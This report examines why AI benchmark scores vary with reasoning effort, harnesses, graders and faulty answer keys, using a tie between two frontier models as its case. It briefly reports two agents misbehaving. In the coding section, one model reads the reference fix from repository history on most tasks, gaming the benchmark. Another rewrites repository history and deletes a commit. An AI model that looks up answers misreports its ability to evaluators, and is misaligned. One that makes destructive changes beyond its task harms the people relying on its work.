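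When more reasoning effort lowers a score, the cause can sometimes be identified. *CLASHarness (2026)*, a benchmark in which models operate a computer, found that raising effort from low to high significantly improved five of ten models and left four unchanged. The tenth, Gemini 3.5 Flash, fell from 13.5% to 3.0%. It got stuck in repetitive reasoning and reached the 20-step limit in 92% of its failed rounds. A higher limit might have reduced the loss, so part of it may be due to the harness.

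Extra work can also make a model fail a task. One task in Sun and colleagues' experiments was to clean up a code repository. GLM-5.2 passed at lower effort. At max effort it did more checking, but it failed because it also rewrote the repository's history and deleted a commit that the grader needed.

Higher effort can also raise a score because the model looks up more answers. The original version of SWE-Bench Pro leaves the real fix in the repository's history, where a model can find it. GPT-5.6 Sol read the fix on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at xhigh. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, its score at xhigh fell from 77% to 59%, so some of the apparent benefit of effort on this benchmark probably came from looking up answers.

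Other experiments found large gains. In *ScrambleToolBench (2026)*, where agents have to work out how to use unfamiliar tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 55% of its episodes at the lower effort and all of them at high. When the tools' behaviour changed during the test, its completion rate rose from 10% to 90%. *SWE-Test (2026)* tested GLM-5.1 on finding software vulnerabilities. With feedback, the model's pass rate was 25% at low, 28% at medium and 38% at high. Without feedback, it was 7%, 3% and 18%. The dip at medium is small, at two passes instead of four in 60 trials.

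The index results are similarly mixed. Astra's total never falls as effort rises, and its largest gain comes at the lowest effort levels. On individual tests, the ranking of the top effort levels is less predictable. Astra's leading score on the physics benchmark CritPt, 72%, came at high effort, two levels below max.

### Which levels should an index compare?

Most index entries show a model at its highest reasoning-effort setting. This is easy to understand and suits a reader who wants to know the best a model can do, whatever the cost. But it rewards developers for adding more expensive settings, and the highest setting doesn't always score best. When Artificial Analysis (2026) ran GPT-6.1 Sol on its coding index in September, it scored 3 points higher at xhigh than at max, which put it 1 point ahead of Astra instead of 2 points behind.

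An evaluator could instead report each model's best result at any level, as OpenAI did in its launch figures for Astra. That would put GPT-6.1 Sol ahead, but it would also favor models with more levels, which have more chances at a lucky score. If five levels have the same true score and each measurement has a typical random error of 1 point, the best of the five will be about 1.2 points too high on average. A model with a single level would have no such upward bias.

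Comparing models at similar cost can reverse their ranking. At max effort on version 5, Claude Opus 5.5 beat GPT-6.1 Sol by 3 points but cost $10.04 per task, against $1.27 for Sol. At low effort, Opus cost $0.98 per task and scored 35, 20 points below Sol's score at $1.27. A company running a million tasks would care more about this comparison than about which model scored highest. However, a price change can alter a cost-based ranking even if the models stay the same. Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release.

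Comparing models at equal token counts would avoid the effect of prices. Kapoor and colleagues found that on three of eight benchmarks, no other model or mixture of models was more accurate than Claude Opus 4.1, an expensive model, for the same number of tokens. For the same cost in dollars, this was true on only one. But companies divide text into tokens differently, and a count of output tokens leaves out the input. For GPT-5.6 Sol at xhigh on SWE-Bench Pro, input made up almost half the cost because each request included the growing record of earlier steps.

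Publishing a model's score at every reasoning-effort level lets readers choose which levels to compare. Artificial Analysis did this for Astra, but some readers objected that it charted Astra at six levels and nearly every rival only at its maximum. OpenAI offers five levels, so the sixth was probably Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Non-reasoning)* entry, which scored 45 on version 4.3.

The objection is partly valid. On a chart of score against cost, the "Pareto frontier" links the entries that no other entry beats on one measure without being worse on the other. A model with six points on the chart has more chances to appear on the frontier, and its cheap settings are more likely to appear there if nobody has plotted its rivals' cheap settings. Artificial Analysis (2026) wrote on 9 September that every Astra level was on the cost frontier, from $0.82 to $3.26 per task, but this result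 partly depended on which rivals it had tested at low effort.

The objection to Astra's additional data points doesn't affect the comparison at the top of the chart, though. At max, Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1's score of 53 with 27,000 output tokens per task instead of 78,000. The lower levels are also worth charting, since medium is Astra's default and many customers will never change it.

Testing every rival in the same way would be fairest, but it takes a lot of computation. On version 5, Astra's five levels together used 2.6 times as many output tokens as max alone. An index provider that can't do this for every model could run each one at its highest level and at its default. Readers would then see both the best available result and what a customer gets without changing the setting.

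### Could a low setting explain Astra's 61?

Astra's behaviour could suggest an error in the effort setting used for its launch result. On GDPval-AA, it took about half as many turns per task as Sol, and lower effort normally reduces the number of turns. Artificial Analysis also recorded only 42 million output tokens for Astra across the whole index, against a median of 62 million for comparable models.

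The published entry is labelled "max", but the label only shows which setting the evaluator meant to test, and the Bedrock case shows that the setting may not reach the model. The token count is better evidence of the setting actually used. On version 5, Astra used about three times as many tokens at max as at medium, and more than five times as many as at low. At those ratios, a max run would have needed roughly 125 million tokens if the 42 million had come from a medium run, and about 220 million if they had come from a low run. Yet Astra at max used only 60 million on version 4.3.2, according to Artificial Analysis, and 54 million on version 5. The 125 and 220 million figures are rough estimates because the versions contain different tests, but a gap that large is hard to explain by the tests alone.

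Xhigh is harder to rule out from the token count, since the same calculation gives about 71 million for max. But such a mistake would have made little difference. Max scored only one point higher than xhigh on version 4.3.2 and two points higher on version 5, so Astra would have scored perhaps 62 or 63 on the launch index, still below Fable 5.1's 66.

OpenAI also published the 61.2 in its launch announcement. The company had strong reason to object if it thought Artificial Analysis had run its new flagship at the wrong setting, and it could have compared the token use with its own tests. A low or medium setting is therefore very unlikely to explain the tie. Astra's small number of turns more probably reflects how the model works at max effort, since Artificial Analysis also found that Astra used a third of Sol's tokens per task in coding tests.

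## How much do the harness and the grader change a score?

The harness can change a score far more than the effort setting does. On the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at max effort in the standard harness, but 96.7% with effort set to none in a harness that used more of OpenAI's API features. Grading faults can matter as much. When researchers corrected SciCode, one of the tests in the Intelligence Index at Astra's launch, the scores of twelve models rose by 29 to 40 percentage points.

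### Astra in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to experiment to find out what the controls do and how to win. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, had about 500 members of the public play the games, and it scores models partly on how many actions they need compared with those people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the following scores and costs for the benchmark's semi-private games, which are separate from the demonstration games that anyone can play online.

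| Effort | Score, standard harness | Score, OpenAI adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, OpenAI adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

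Changing the effort setting moved Astra's score by up to 45 points in the standard harness but by about 3 in the adapter. An evaluator who used only one harness would have drawn the wrong general conclusion about how much effort matters on these games. The adapter also cost less to run at every effort level. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times as fast in the adapter.

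### Keeping the model's reasoning

Each action in a game is a new request, and a model doesn't remember earlier requests by itself, so the harness or the API has to supply whatever the model needs from them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.6 Sol played in the standard harness in July, the model could see its past moves and the brief notes it had written with them, but the harness discarded its private reasoning after every action.

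Suppose that on move 40 the model works out that a yellow tile opens a door, and plans its next five moves. On move 41, all it sees from move 40 is that it stepped left and the note it wrote. If the note left out the rule about the tile, the model has to rediscover it. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so in a long game the model lost its early moves.

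The adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. It also replaces deletion with compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue it. With these two settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol used only a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI reports only the combined gain, so it's unclear how much each setting contributed.

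OpenAI stood to gain from showing that the official score understated its model's ability, but ARC Prize confirmed the effect in its own runs of Astra. Both settings are general API features that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT and Codex, and neither contains hints about the games.

### Why 99.9% against 7.8% was misleading

OpenAI's launch announcement listed Astra at 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and Sol at 7.8%. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that Astra had used OpenAI's own harness, while Sol had used the standard one. A fair comparison puts both models in the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8% on the semi-private games. Of the 92-point difference in the announcement, 37 points come from switching Astra to OpenAI's harness, and 55 remain when both models use the standard one.

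The mismatched figures spread widely. The Next Web acknowledged in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage had repeated them without the caveat.

Sol's 38.3% can't be fairly compared with Astra's 99.9% either, because Sol's score is from the public games, which seem to be easier. In the standard harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. If the adapter raised its semi-private score in the same proportion, Sol would get about 22%. That is only a guess, but it suggests that Astra would be far ahead in either harness, though by less than in the misleading comparison.

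A smaller mismatch affected FrontierCode, the test of changes to real software. OpenAI gave Astra an extra instruction, similar to part of its Codex instructions, to avoid unnecessary test files and follow the conventions of the existing code. FrontierCode grades whether a maintainer would accept a change, so the instruction could well help. The footnote about it is attached only to Astra's scores, so some of Astra's 5.8-point lead over Sol may come from the instruction, though OpenAI says it did not optimise the wording for the test.

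### Harness effects on other tests

ARC-AGI-3 is an extreme case, but harnesses had already caused large differences on coding tests. In 2025, Epoch AI found that switching harnesses changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15 points, or 75 of the benchmark's 500 problems. It also found that the choice of harness matters most for weaker models.

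The API format can also change a score, even when the rest of the harness stays the same, as with MiniMax's 23-point difference on tau-bench. OpenAI reported a much smaller effect on SWE-bench Verified, where its newer Responses API improved scores by up to 3%. Both figures come from companies that want customers to use their own formats, but the ARC-AGI-3 results show how a format that loses the model's reasoning could cause a difference as large as MiniMax's.

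Changing the harness doesn't always change how models compare. Artificial Analysis ran Terminal-Bench 4.0 in the common harness mini-swe-agent for the Intelligence Index and in OpenAI's Codex for its Coding Agent Index.

| Harness | Astra | Sol | Astra's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | 59% | 40% | 19 points |
| Codex | 56% | 37% | 19 points |

Both models did slightly worse in their developer's own product. The 3-point drop is only two of the 66 tasks, so it may be chance. Either way, it wouldn't change a reader's conclusion about which model was better at this kind of work.

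### Did Stirrup keep Astra's reasoning?

GDPval-AA, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and τ³-Banking made up half the weight of the Intelligence Index when Astra launched. In each of these tests, a model works through many requests. If the harness for any of them discarded Astra's reasoning, Astra's score could have been too low.

Artificial Analysis ran GDPval-AA, on which Astra's rating fell by about 80 Elo points, in its own open-source harness, *Stirrup* (2025). Stirrup lets a model choose how to approach a task. On GDPval-AA, when a conversation fills more than 70% of the text the model can take in at once, Stirrup prompts the model to summarize its work and the remaining steps. It then clears the earlier turns and continues from the task and the summary.

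Stirrup can also preserve reasoning between turns. In Stirrup's documentation, Artificial Analysis' *OpenResponses Client* describes a component for OpenAI's Responses API that, by default, continues from the previous response stored at OpenAI. The component can instead receive the reasoning in encrypted form and send it back unchanged. But Stirrup has another component for Chat Completions, and the available sources don't show which component, or which version of Stirrup, Artificial Analysis used for Astra. We therefore don't know whether Astra kept its reasoning during the launch test.

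Weak evidence suggests that Astra kept its reasoning on the index. Sol used about six times as many output tokens on the public ARC-AGI-3 games when it lost its reasoning, whereas Astra used unusually few tokens on the index. OpenAI had also written about this kind of fault five weeks earlier, yet it published the index score of 61.2 without complaining of one.

A harness fault on GDPval-AA could also have only a limited effect on the index. The test made up 20% of the index under the weights Artificial Analysis (2026) published in June, so a model lost one index point for every 100 Elo points it lost on the test. To hide a four-point improvement on its own, a fault in Stirrup would have had to lower Astra's rating by 400 points without also lowering Sol's, but a shared harness that discards reasoning is likely to hurt both models.

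The harness's effect is harder to judge on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The earlier arithmetic suggested that Astra scored below Sol on that test, CritPt, or both. Artificial Analysis ran Terminal-Bench 2.1 in the Terminus 2 harness, then switched to mini-swe-agent for version 4.0, on which Astra led by 19 points. Terminus 2 may have suited Astra badly, but the tasks changed along with the harness, so we can't tell from the new result which change made the difference.

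### Extracting the answer

The grader first has to find the answer in the model's response. On the multiple-choice test GPQA Diamond, Artificial Analysis told models to end with a line such as "Answer: C", and a program searched for that pattern. If the program found no match, it tried eight looser patterns in order, such as "answer is C", until one matched. If that pattern matched more than once, the program took the last match, in case the model had corrected itself.

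The looser patterns can pick the wrong letter. Suppose a model ignores the requested format and ends with "The correct option is C, since A violates conservation of energy." None of the first seven fallback patterns matches. The eighth accepts any capital letter followed by a space or punctuation mark, so it matches both C and A. The program takes the last match, so it records A and marks a correct answer wrong.

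Such failures should be rare in a model that follows instructions, but they become serious when a new model habitually uses a format the program doesn't expect. For example, the published pattern for extracting Python code requires a block labelled "python" and would miss code labelled "py". An evaluator who saw only the score might conclude that the model couldn't program.

### Faulty answer keys

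SciCode asks models to write code for research problems, mostly in the natural sciences, and tests each step of the solution. Its leading scores had bunched together by July 2026, and Artificial Analysis gave both GPT-5.6 Sol and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, 56%. *SciCode-Verified* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) checked all 65 test problems and found 263 defects, 192 of which could make the grader reject a correct solution.

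Some reference answers were wrong. One had a sign error that broke a basic property of the rotation it was supposed to describe. Other problems left a choice open but accepted only one option. Some tests required agreement to 15 decimal places, finer than ordinary computer arithmetic can guarantee, and others required a particular sequence of random numbers. A proofreader would miss most of these defects, because finding 150 of the 192 took specialist knowledge of physics or mathematics.

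The researchers corrected the problems, dropped one that had no unique answer, and ran twelve models on the old and new versions in the same harness. These are the results for five of the models, by share of steps solved.

| Model | Original SciCode | Corrected SciCode |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 60.3% | 89.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.2% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.2% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.7% | 95.1% |
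| GLM-5.2 | 50.2% | 84.3% |

A simple formula shows why faulty grading makes models look alike. Let S be a model's true score, a the share of correct answers that the grader rejects, and b the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

measured score = S(1 − a) + (1 − S)b

and the measured gap between two models is the true gap multiplied by (1 − a − b). If a grader rejects 40% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, a true lead of 10 points appears as 6. Sol's lead over GLM-5.2 behaved much like this, at 14 points on the corrected test and 8 on the original.

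This kind of error can shrink a lead but not reverse it if it affects every model equally, which apparently wasn't the case here. Kimi K3 ranked first of the twelve models on the original steps but tenth on the corrected ones. Part of that fall may be chance, since Hu and colleagues ran most models only once. They also reviewed their own corrections, and adding a missing convention to a question might make it slightly easier as well as fairer. Still, when they traced the newly solved steps for four models, all 164 led back to a documented correction.

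Astra wasn't among the twelve models, so its corrected score is unknown. At launch it trailed Sol on SciCode by 2 to 3 points, or six to nine steps. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the version of the software libraries used for grading determined whether a model passed seven to nine steps. But those steps were nearly the same for every model, so an outdated library would have lowered Astra's and Sol's scores by similar amounts.

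### When the grader is a model

On Humanity's Last Exam, the grader is a language model instructed to judge only whether a response matches the reference answer, without solving the problem itself. This prevents it from grading against its own mistaken solution, but it also can't correct an error in the answer key.

On 6 August 2026, in version 4.1.1 of its index, Artificial Analysis replaced three graders with one newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna at medium effort. The old graders were GPT-4o on Humanity's Last Exam, Qwen3 235B on the long-document test AA-LCR, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview on AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis chose Luna because its verdicts agreed strongly with human graders'. The same update fixed the grading of τ³-Banking, which had misgraded some attempts in which the tested model ran into a problem and recovered.

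Most models' index scores changed by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 at xhigh effort gained 2.7. The four affected tests made up 44% of the index, so the model's scores on them must have risen by about 6 points on average. Artificial Analysis didn't say which test caused the gain. This case shows that a grader can agree well with people overall and still underrate one model, perhaps because of how that model phrases its answers.

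The change can't have caused the tie between Astra and Sol, because Artificial Analysis updated all its published scores to the new version almost a month before Astra's launch. The same graders scored both models. A grader could still have handled one model's style worse than the other's, but nobody has published evidence of that.

Model graders affect scores more when they judge quality than when they match answers. For AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis randomly picks one model from a panel of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models to judge each comparison between files, so that no single company's model decides every match. The panel currently includes GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also an entry in the index. Using three companies' models reduces any bias a judge has toward work like its own, but doesn't remove it.

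### Time limits

SciCode's grader runs the code a model has written. Until September, Artificial Analysis stopped any program still running after 60 seconds and counted it as a failure. A correct program that needed 70 seconds therefore scored the same as a wrong one. In version 4.2, the day after Astra's launch, Artificial Analysis raised the limit to 300 seconds and isolated the programs from one another so that slow but correct code would no longer fail. The isolation was probably meant to keep programs from competing for the same computer's resources.

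Such a limit can penalise a better model if it writes more careful but slower code. The announcement doesn't include the number of answers that had failed for this reason, so it's unclear whether Astra lost more from the old limit than Sol did. Artificial Analysis could settle this by publishing the number of timeouts for each model.

Harnesses have time limits too. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a command stops after 30 seconds unless the model runs it in the background. This limit partly tests whether the model can manage long calculations, a useful skill for a research assistant. Limits on the whole task are a bigger problem, because a slow endpoint leaves the model less time to work. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, Artificial Analysis allowed at least two hours per task and found that its limits mainly stopped models that were stuck in a loop.

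### One common harness or each developer's best?

Running every model in the same harness makes it easier to attribute a difference in scores to the models. ARC Prize built a minimal standard harness for this reason, and also because it believes a future artificial general intelligence shouldn't need more. Artificial Analysis doesn't use the developers' own PDF features on GDP.pdf because they could introduce differences unrelated to the model.

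But the same harness doesn't suit every model equally well. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so a harness that discards it tests them under conditions that ChatGPT or Codex customers don't face. OpenAI writes that it had also traced an earlier, surprisingly low public score to a generic harness that dropped reasoning.

Using each developer's best harness brings the test closer to real use, but makes it hard to tell how much of the score comes from the model and how much from the harness. Epoch AI warns that evaluators who customise a harness for each model may end up tuning it to the test. According to The Next Web, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 but completed every level in a harness that Nvidia built. In a separate experiment by ARC Prize, Astra could run code and wrote a maze solver and other tools for individual games. ARC Prize describes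 the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

Developers' harnesses also make results harder for outsiders to inspect. *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In*, a Mozilla.ai blog post, accepts that OpenAI's gains on ARC-AGI-3 are real but objects that the preserved reasoning stays on OpenAI's servers or comes back encrypted. This makes it harder to build systems that can switch to another company's model.

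A common harness is the better default for an index that compares models, provided that it preserves their reasoning wherever the developer's API allows this. Letting a model keep its own earlier work gives it no information about the test, but results that use tools or advice written specially for a benchmark need a separate label. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes the standard harness from the provider adapters.

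When a new model unexpectedly ties with its predecessor, the most informative check is to run both models in both harnesses. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra led by 19 points in each harness, so the choice of harness probably did not create the lead. On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize has published three of the four results needed for the same check, all but Sol's score on the semi-private games with the adapter.

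## How can a testing error be told from a real tie?

An evaluator should rule out chance before looking for a testing error. Language models answer with some randomness, so repeated runs of the same model give slightly different scores. Two equally good models also often get the same whole-number score.

### How often chance produces a tie

For version 4.2 of the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis estimated a 95% confidence interval "of less than ±1%" by running all the index's datasets more than ten times on "certain models". The interval therefore covers random variation between runs. It doesn't cover a wrong setting that affects every run in the same way, or how scores would change with a different set of questions. It's unclear whether 1% means one index point, which is the more cautious reading, or 1% of the score, which would be 0.6 points for a model at 61.

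A 95% interval of ±1 point corresponds to a standard deviation, or typical random error, of about 0.51 points (1 / 1.96). The difference between two models' scores includes both models' errors, so its standard deviation is √2 × 0.51, or about 0.72 points. The table shows how often two models would get the same rounded score, averaged over all possible positions of their true scores between whole numbers.

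| True gap between the models | Chance of the same rounded score |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 48% |
| 1 point | 23% |
| 2 points | 3% |
| 3 points | 0.06% |
| 4 points | 0.0003% |

Two equally able models tie about half the time, and models with a real one-point difference tie in almost a quarter of cases. Models with a real four-point difference practically never tie. Even if the noise were twice as large as Artificial Analysis estimated, they would tie in fewer than 1 in 100 cases.

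At launch, GPT-6 Astra's unrounded lead over GPT-5.6 Sol was 0.3 points, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to +1.7. Astra may therefore have been slightly worse than Sol on those tests, or up to 1.7 points better. For a reader who expected a four-point lead, that range is too narrow for chance to explain the tie. Either the tests didn't measure Astra's improvements, or a fault lowered its score or raised Sol's.

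Version 5 might be noisier because it gives a lot of weight to a few small benchmarks. Its noise would be greatest if the model had a 50% chance of passing every task. In that case, Terminal-Bench-Science, with 210 attempts, would have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, which its 15% weight reduces to 0.52 points on the index. Doing the same for the other benchmarks except AA-Briefcase, and taking the square root of the sum of the squares, gives an interval of about ±1.7 points. The real interval should be narrower, because a model almost always passes some tasks and almost always fails others.

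### Ties that passed without suspicion

When many models are scored on a short scale, some are bound to get the same score. If ten models each got one of twenty whole-number scores at random, at least two would match 93% of the time.

Besides Astra's tie with Claude Fable 5.1 at 53, version 4.3 of the index had a tie at 42 between GLM-5.3-Flash, which cost $0.25 per task, and GPT-5.6 Terra, which cost $1.40. In November, GPT-6.2 Sol matched Astra at 57 for about 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The same month, Meta's Muse Ember matched Claude Haiku 5.5 at 36.

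A tie from August was arguably stranger than Astra's. Willison (2026) noted that Qwen 3.8 27B, with only 27 billion parameters, had scored 52, the same as GPT-5.6 Luna at max effort. Qwen was one point behind GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.7 trillion. Willison called the small model "truly astonishing" and didn't suspect a faulty test.

People seem to question a tie when they expected the newer or more expensive model to win. That expectation can be reasonable, but it comes from outside the index. The equal scores themselves are no more suspicious when people expected a winner than when they didn't.

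### The trace each fault leaves

If a testing fault causes the old model to answer under the new model's name, an evaluator should expect an exact tie between the two. Failed requests or a poor grader can lower a score by any amount, so they would produce an exact tie only by coincidence. An evaluator can learn more about which fault occurred from the results on each test and the records of the run than from the total score.

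| Cause of the tie | Scores on the separate tests | Tokens, replies and other records |
|---|---|---|
| The old model answered | Match the old model's on every test, apart from chance | The old model's token use, number of turns and wrong answers |
| API requests failed | Losses concentrated in one test, in the longest tasks or in one period of time | Blank or cut-off replies, error codes |
| Reasoning effort was too low | Losses mainly on hard tasks and tasks with many steps; different effort levels score the same | Too few tokens for the stated level |
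| The harness discarded the model's reasoning | Losses on tasks with many requests, but not on single questions | Often more tokens, because the model repeats its work |
| The grader was faulty | Several models affected on the same test | Correct answers among those marked wrong |
| Gains and losses cancelled out | Clearly different from the old model's, with the same weighted sum | Normal, and a new run gives similar scores |

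To judge whether two sets of scores match, an evaluator needs to know how much each test varies by chance. In the noisiest case, two runs of the same model could differ by almost 10 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 198 attempts. On HLE-Diamond, which has 1,000 questions, they should differ by no more than about 4 points. An evaluator can therefore detect a substituted model more easily with a large question set.

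Failed requests and low effort can both reduce the number of tokens. An evaluator can tell them apart by checking the stop reasons, since a low-effort answer ends normally and a failed one usually doesn't. Failures can also occur in the sandbox, the isolated computer where a model works on a task. Artificial Analysis says it revised its GDPval-AA ratings during version 4.0 to make them less sensitive to rare sandbox failures. An evaluator who checked only the API's error codes would have missed those failures.

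Grading faults are the easiest to isolate, because the evaluator can regrade the saved answers without running the model again. Artificial Analysis did this in November, when it adopted more robust grading from the CritPt team and regraded every model on that test. If a score changes after regrading, the model's behaviour can't be the reason. But the grader may still be at fault even if scores don't shift across many models, as the case of Muse Spark 1.2 suggests.

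### Which faults fit Astra's results?

Sol almost certainly didn't answer all the questions meant for Astra. On AA-Omniscience, Sol's hallucination rate was 92% and Astra's was 51%. Even if Sol had missed only 1,000 of the 6,000 questions then in the benchmark, chance would have moved its rate by less than two points either way. Astra also scored 6 points higher than Sol on Humanity's Last Exam. Two runs of one model should differ by at most about 3 points on the 2,158 questions that Artificial Analysis uses from that exam. On GDPval-AA, Astra took about half as many turns as Sol.

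This evidence rules out Sol, but not an early or faulty build of Astra, which could also hallucinate less than Sol and take fewer turns. To check for such a build, Artificial Analysis could use the statistical tests for model identity to compare the answers it saved at launch with new answers from Astra's public endpoint.

Blank replies could in principle have caused the fall in hallucinations if the grader counted them as declined questions, but they would also have lowered Astra's accuracy, which rose by 4 points. For example, if Sol answers half of the questions correctly, about 29% of its replies would have to be blank to bring its hallucination rate down from 92% to 51%, and its accuracy would fall from 50% to 36%.

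Missing files could also have lowered Astra's rating on GDPval-AA, since a model that submits nothing should lose the comparison. If Astra was as good as Sol at these tasks, its files would have to be missing for about 50 of the 220 tasks (23%) to put it 80 Elo points behind. Anyone who opened the folder of submissions would have noticed that many missing files, but a smaller number could still have contributed to the gap.

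Astra's token use makes a low or medium effort setting very unlikely, but the published figures can't rule out a fault confined to a few tests. Astra's scores on τ³-Banking, SciCode and AA-LCR, which made up 28% of the index, were within 2 to 3 points of Sol's, close enough that Sol could have produced them. If a wrong setting had sent only these three tests to Sol, and Astra would really have scored 10 points higher on each, Astra's index score would be about 3 points too low. Nobody has reported such a mistake, and it would have required different settings for different tests.

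Terminal-Bench 2.1 deserves the closest look because a drop of five to seven points there would complete the numerical explanation of the tie. But a drop of about that size could happen without a testing error. Sun and colleagues found that Sol solved about 85% of these tasks, and two runs of a model at that level, with 267 attempts each, could differ by up to six points by chance. Any testing error would also have had a limited effect on the index. If Astra scored around 79%, raising that to a perfect score would have added about 3.4 points to the index.

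The simplest explanation is that Astra's gains and losses cancelled out, perhaps with some bad luck on Terminal-Bench. Part of the loss on GDPval-AA also remained after the September revision of the ratings. But the revision may have reused the files Astra submitted at launch. If so, it couldn't have revealed a fault in how Astra produced them.

### Comparing answers question by question

Two models with the same average can succeed on very different questions, so item-level results (those for each question) are better evidence than any total. Suppose two models each answer 60% of 1,000 questions correctly, and their successes are statistically independent. They are both right on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the questions and both wrong on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, so they get the same result on 52%, or 520 questions.

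Two runs of a single model agree far more often. If the model has a 95% chance of success on 61% of the questions and a 5% chance on the rest, it also averages 60%, but its two runs get the same result on about 90% of the questions. An agreement rate near 90% would therefore suggest that both scores came from one model, while a rate near 52% would show that they came from two different models.

Real pairs of models fall between these figures, because some questions are harder for everyone. Suppose two models each get 90% of the easy half of a test right and 30% of the hard half, and their answers are otherwise unrelated. Both models still average 60%, but they now agree on 82% of the easy questions and 58% of the hard ones, or 70% overall.

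Wrong answers carry more information, since there are usually several ways to be wrong. But models' mistakes aren't independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions from the Helm leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the average was 42%, against 12.7% expected by chance.

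Agreement was higher for models from the same company and for pairs of more accurate models. Astra and Sol share a developer and are both very accurate, so they should make many of the same mistakes even if the evaluator tested both properly. Kim and colleagues' statistical model of the Helm data implies an agreement rate of about 76% for two models from the same company that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average.

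Some pairs agreed much more than that. Two Llama models chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time, which is unsurprising because one was built from the other. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 did so 99.87% of the time, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. The following counts apply these rates to the 160 questions that both models got wrong in the example above.

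| Relationship between the models | Same wrong answer, out of 160 |
|---|---|
| Random choice among three wrong options | 53 |
| Average pair on Helm | 96 |
| Same company, both more accurate than average | about 121 |
| The two related Llama models | 155 |
| text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3 | 160 |

If Astra and Sol shared 120 wrong answers, an evaluator would have no reason for alarm, but 155 would need an explanation. These figures come from older models and multiple-choice questions, so it is safer to compare the suspicious run with a second run of the old model and a run of a rival's model, all on the same questions.

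Newer models seem to share mistakes too, though the evidence is thin. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 GPQA questions and found that they shared some wrong answers, which each model tended to give consistently. The overlap wasn't statistically significant, because only 12 questions had shared wrong answers. The study also rejected one third as the baseline for chance agreement, since models choose options in some positions more often than others. If two models, when wrong, both pick the same three wrong options 50%, 25% and 25% of the time, they will agree on an average of 37.5% of the questions they both get wrong, even if their choices are independent.

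Agreement on an answer marked wrong may also mean that the answer key is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in the MMLU-Pro test that all 37 models in the study got wrong. On some of them, all 37 chose the same one of the nine wrong answers. An expert should check such questions first, because the models may have answered them correctly.

The choice of test matters as well. At Astra's launch, GPQA Diamond was the index's classic multiple-choice test, but OpenAI's scores for Sol and Astra imply that they got only about 11 and 8 of its 198 questions wrong. They could therefore share at most about eight mistakes, which is too few to identify a model. AA-Omniscience would have been far better because it has thousands of questions and open answers. Two models are less likely to invent the same wrong date or name by chance than to pick the same wrong option.

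Item-level results can also show how precise a tie is. Suppose two models each score 60% on 1,000 questions. If only one model is right on 480 of them, 240 for each model, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about √480 ≈ 22 questions, or 2.2 points. If only one is right on just 100 questions, 50 for each, the standard deviation is 10 questions, or 1 point. The second tie is stronger evidence that the models are equally good at that kind of question.

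### Comparing with the developer's own figures

If an evaluator has made a mistake, its score may differ from the one the developer published for the same test. Epoch AI made this comparison for eight developers' GPQA Diamond scores, mainly to find out whether the developers had exaggerated. For each model it calculated

z = (developer's score − Epoch's score) / standard error

where the standard error is the uncertainty in Epoch's own score. A z above 1.96 or below −1.96 would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

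| Model | Developer's score | Epoch's score | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 3.2 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 | −0.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 | 0.15 |
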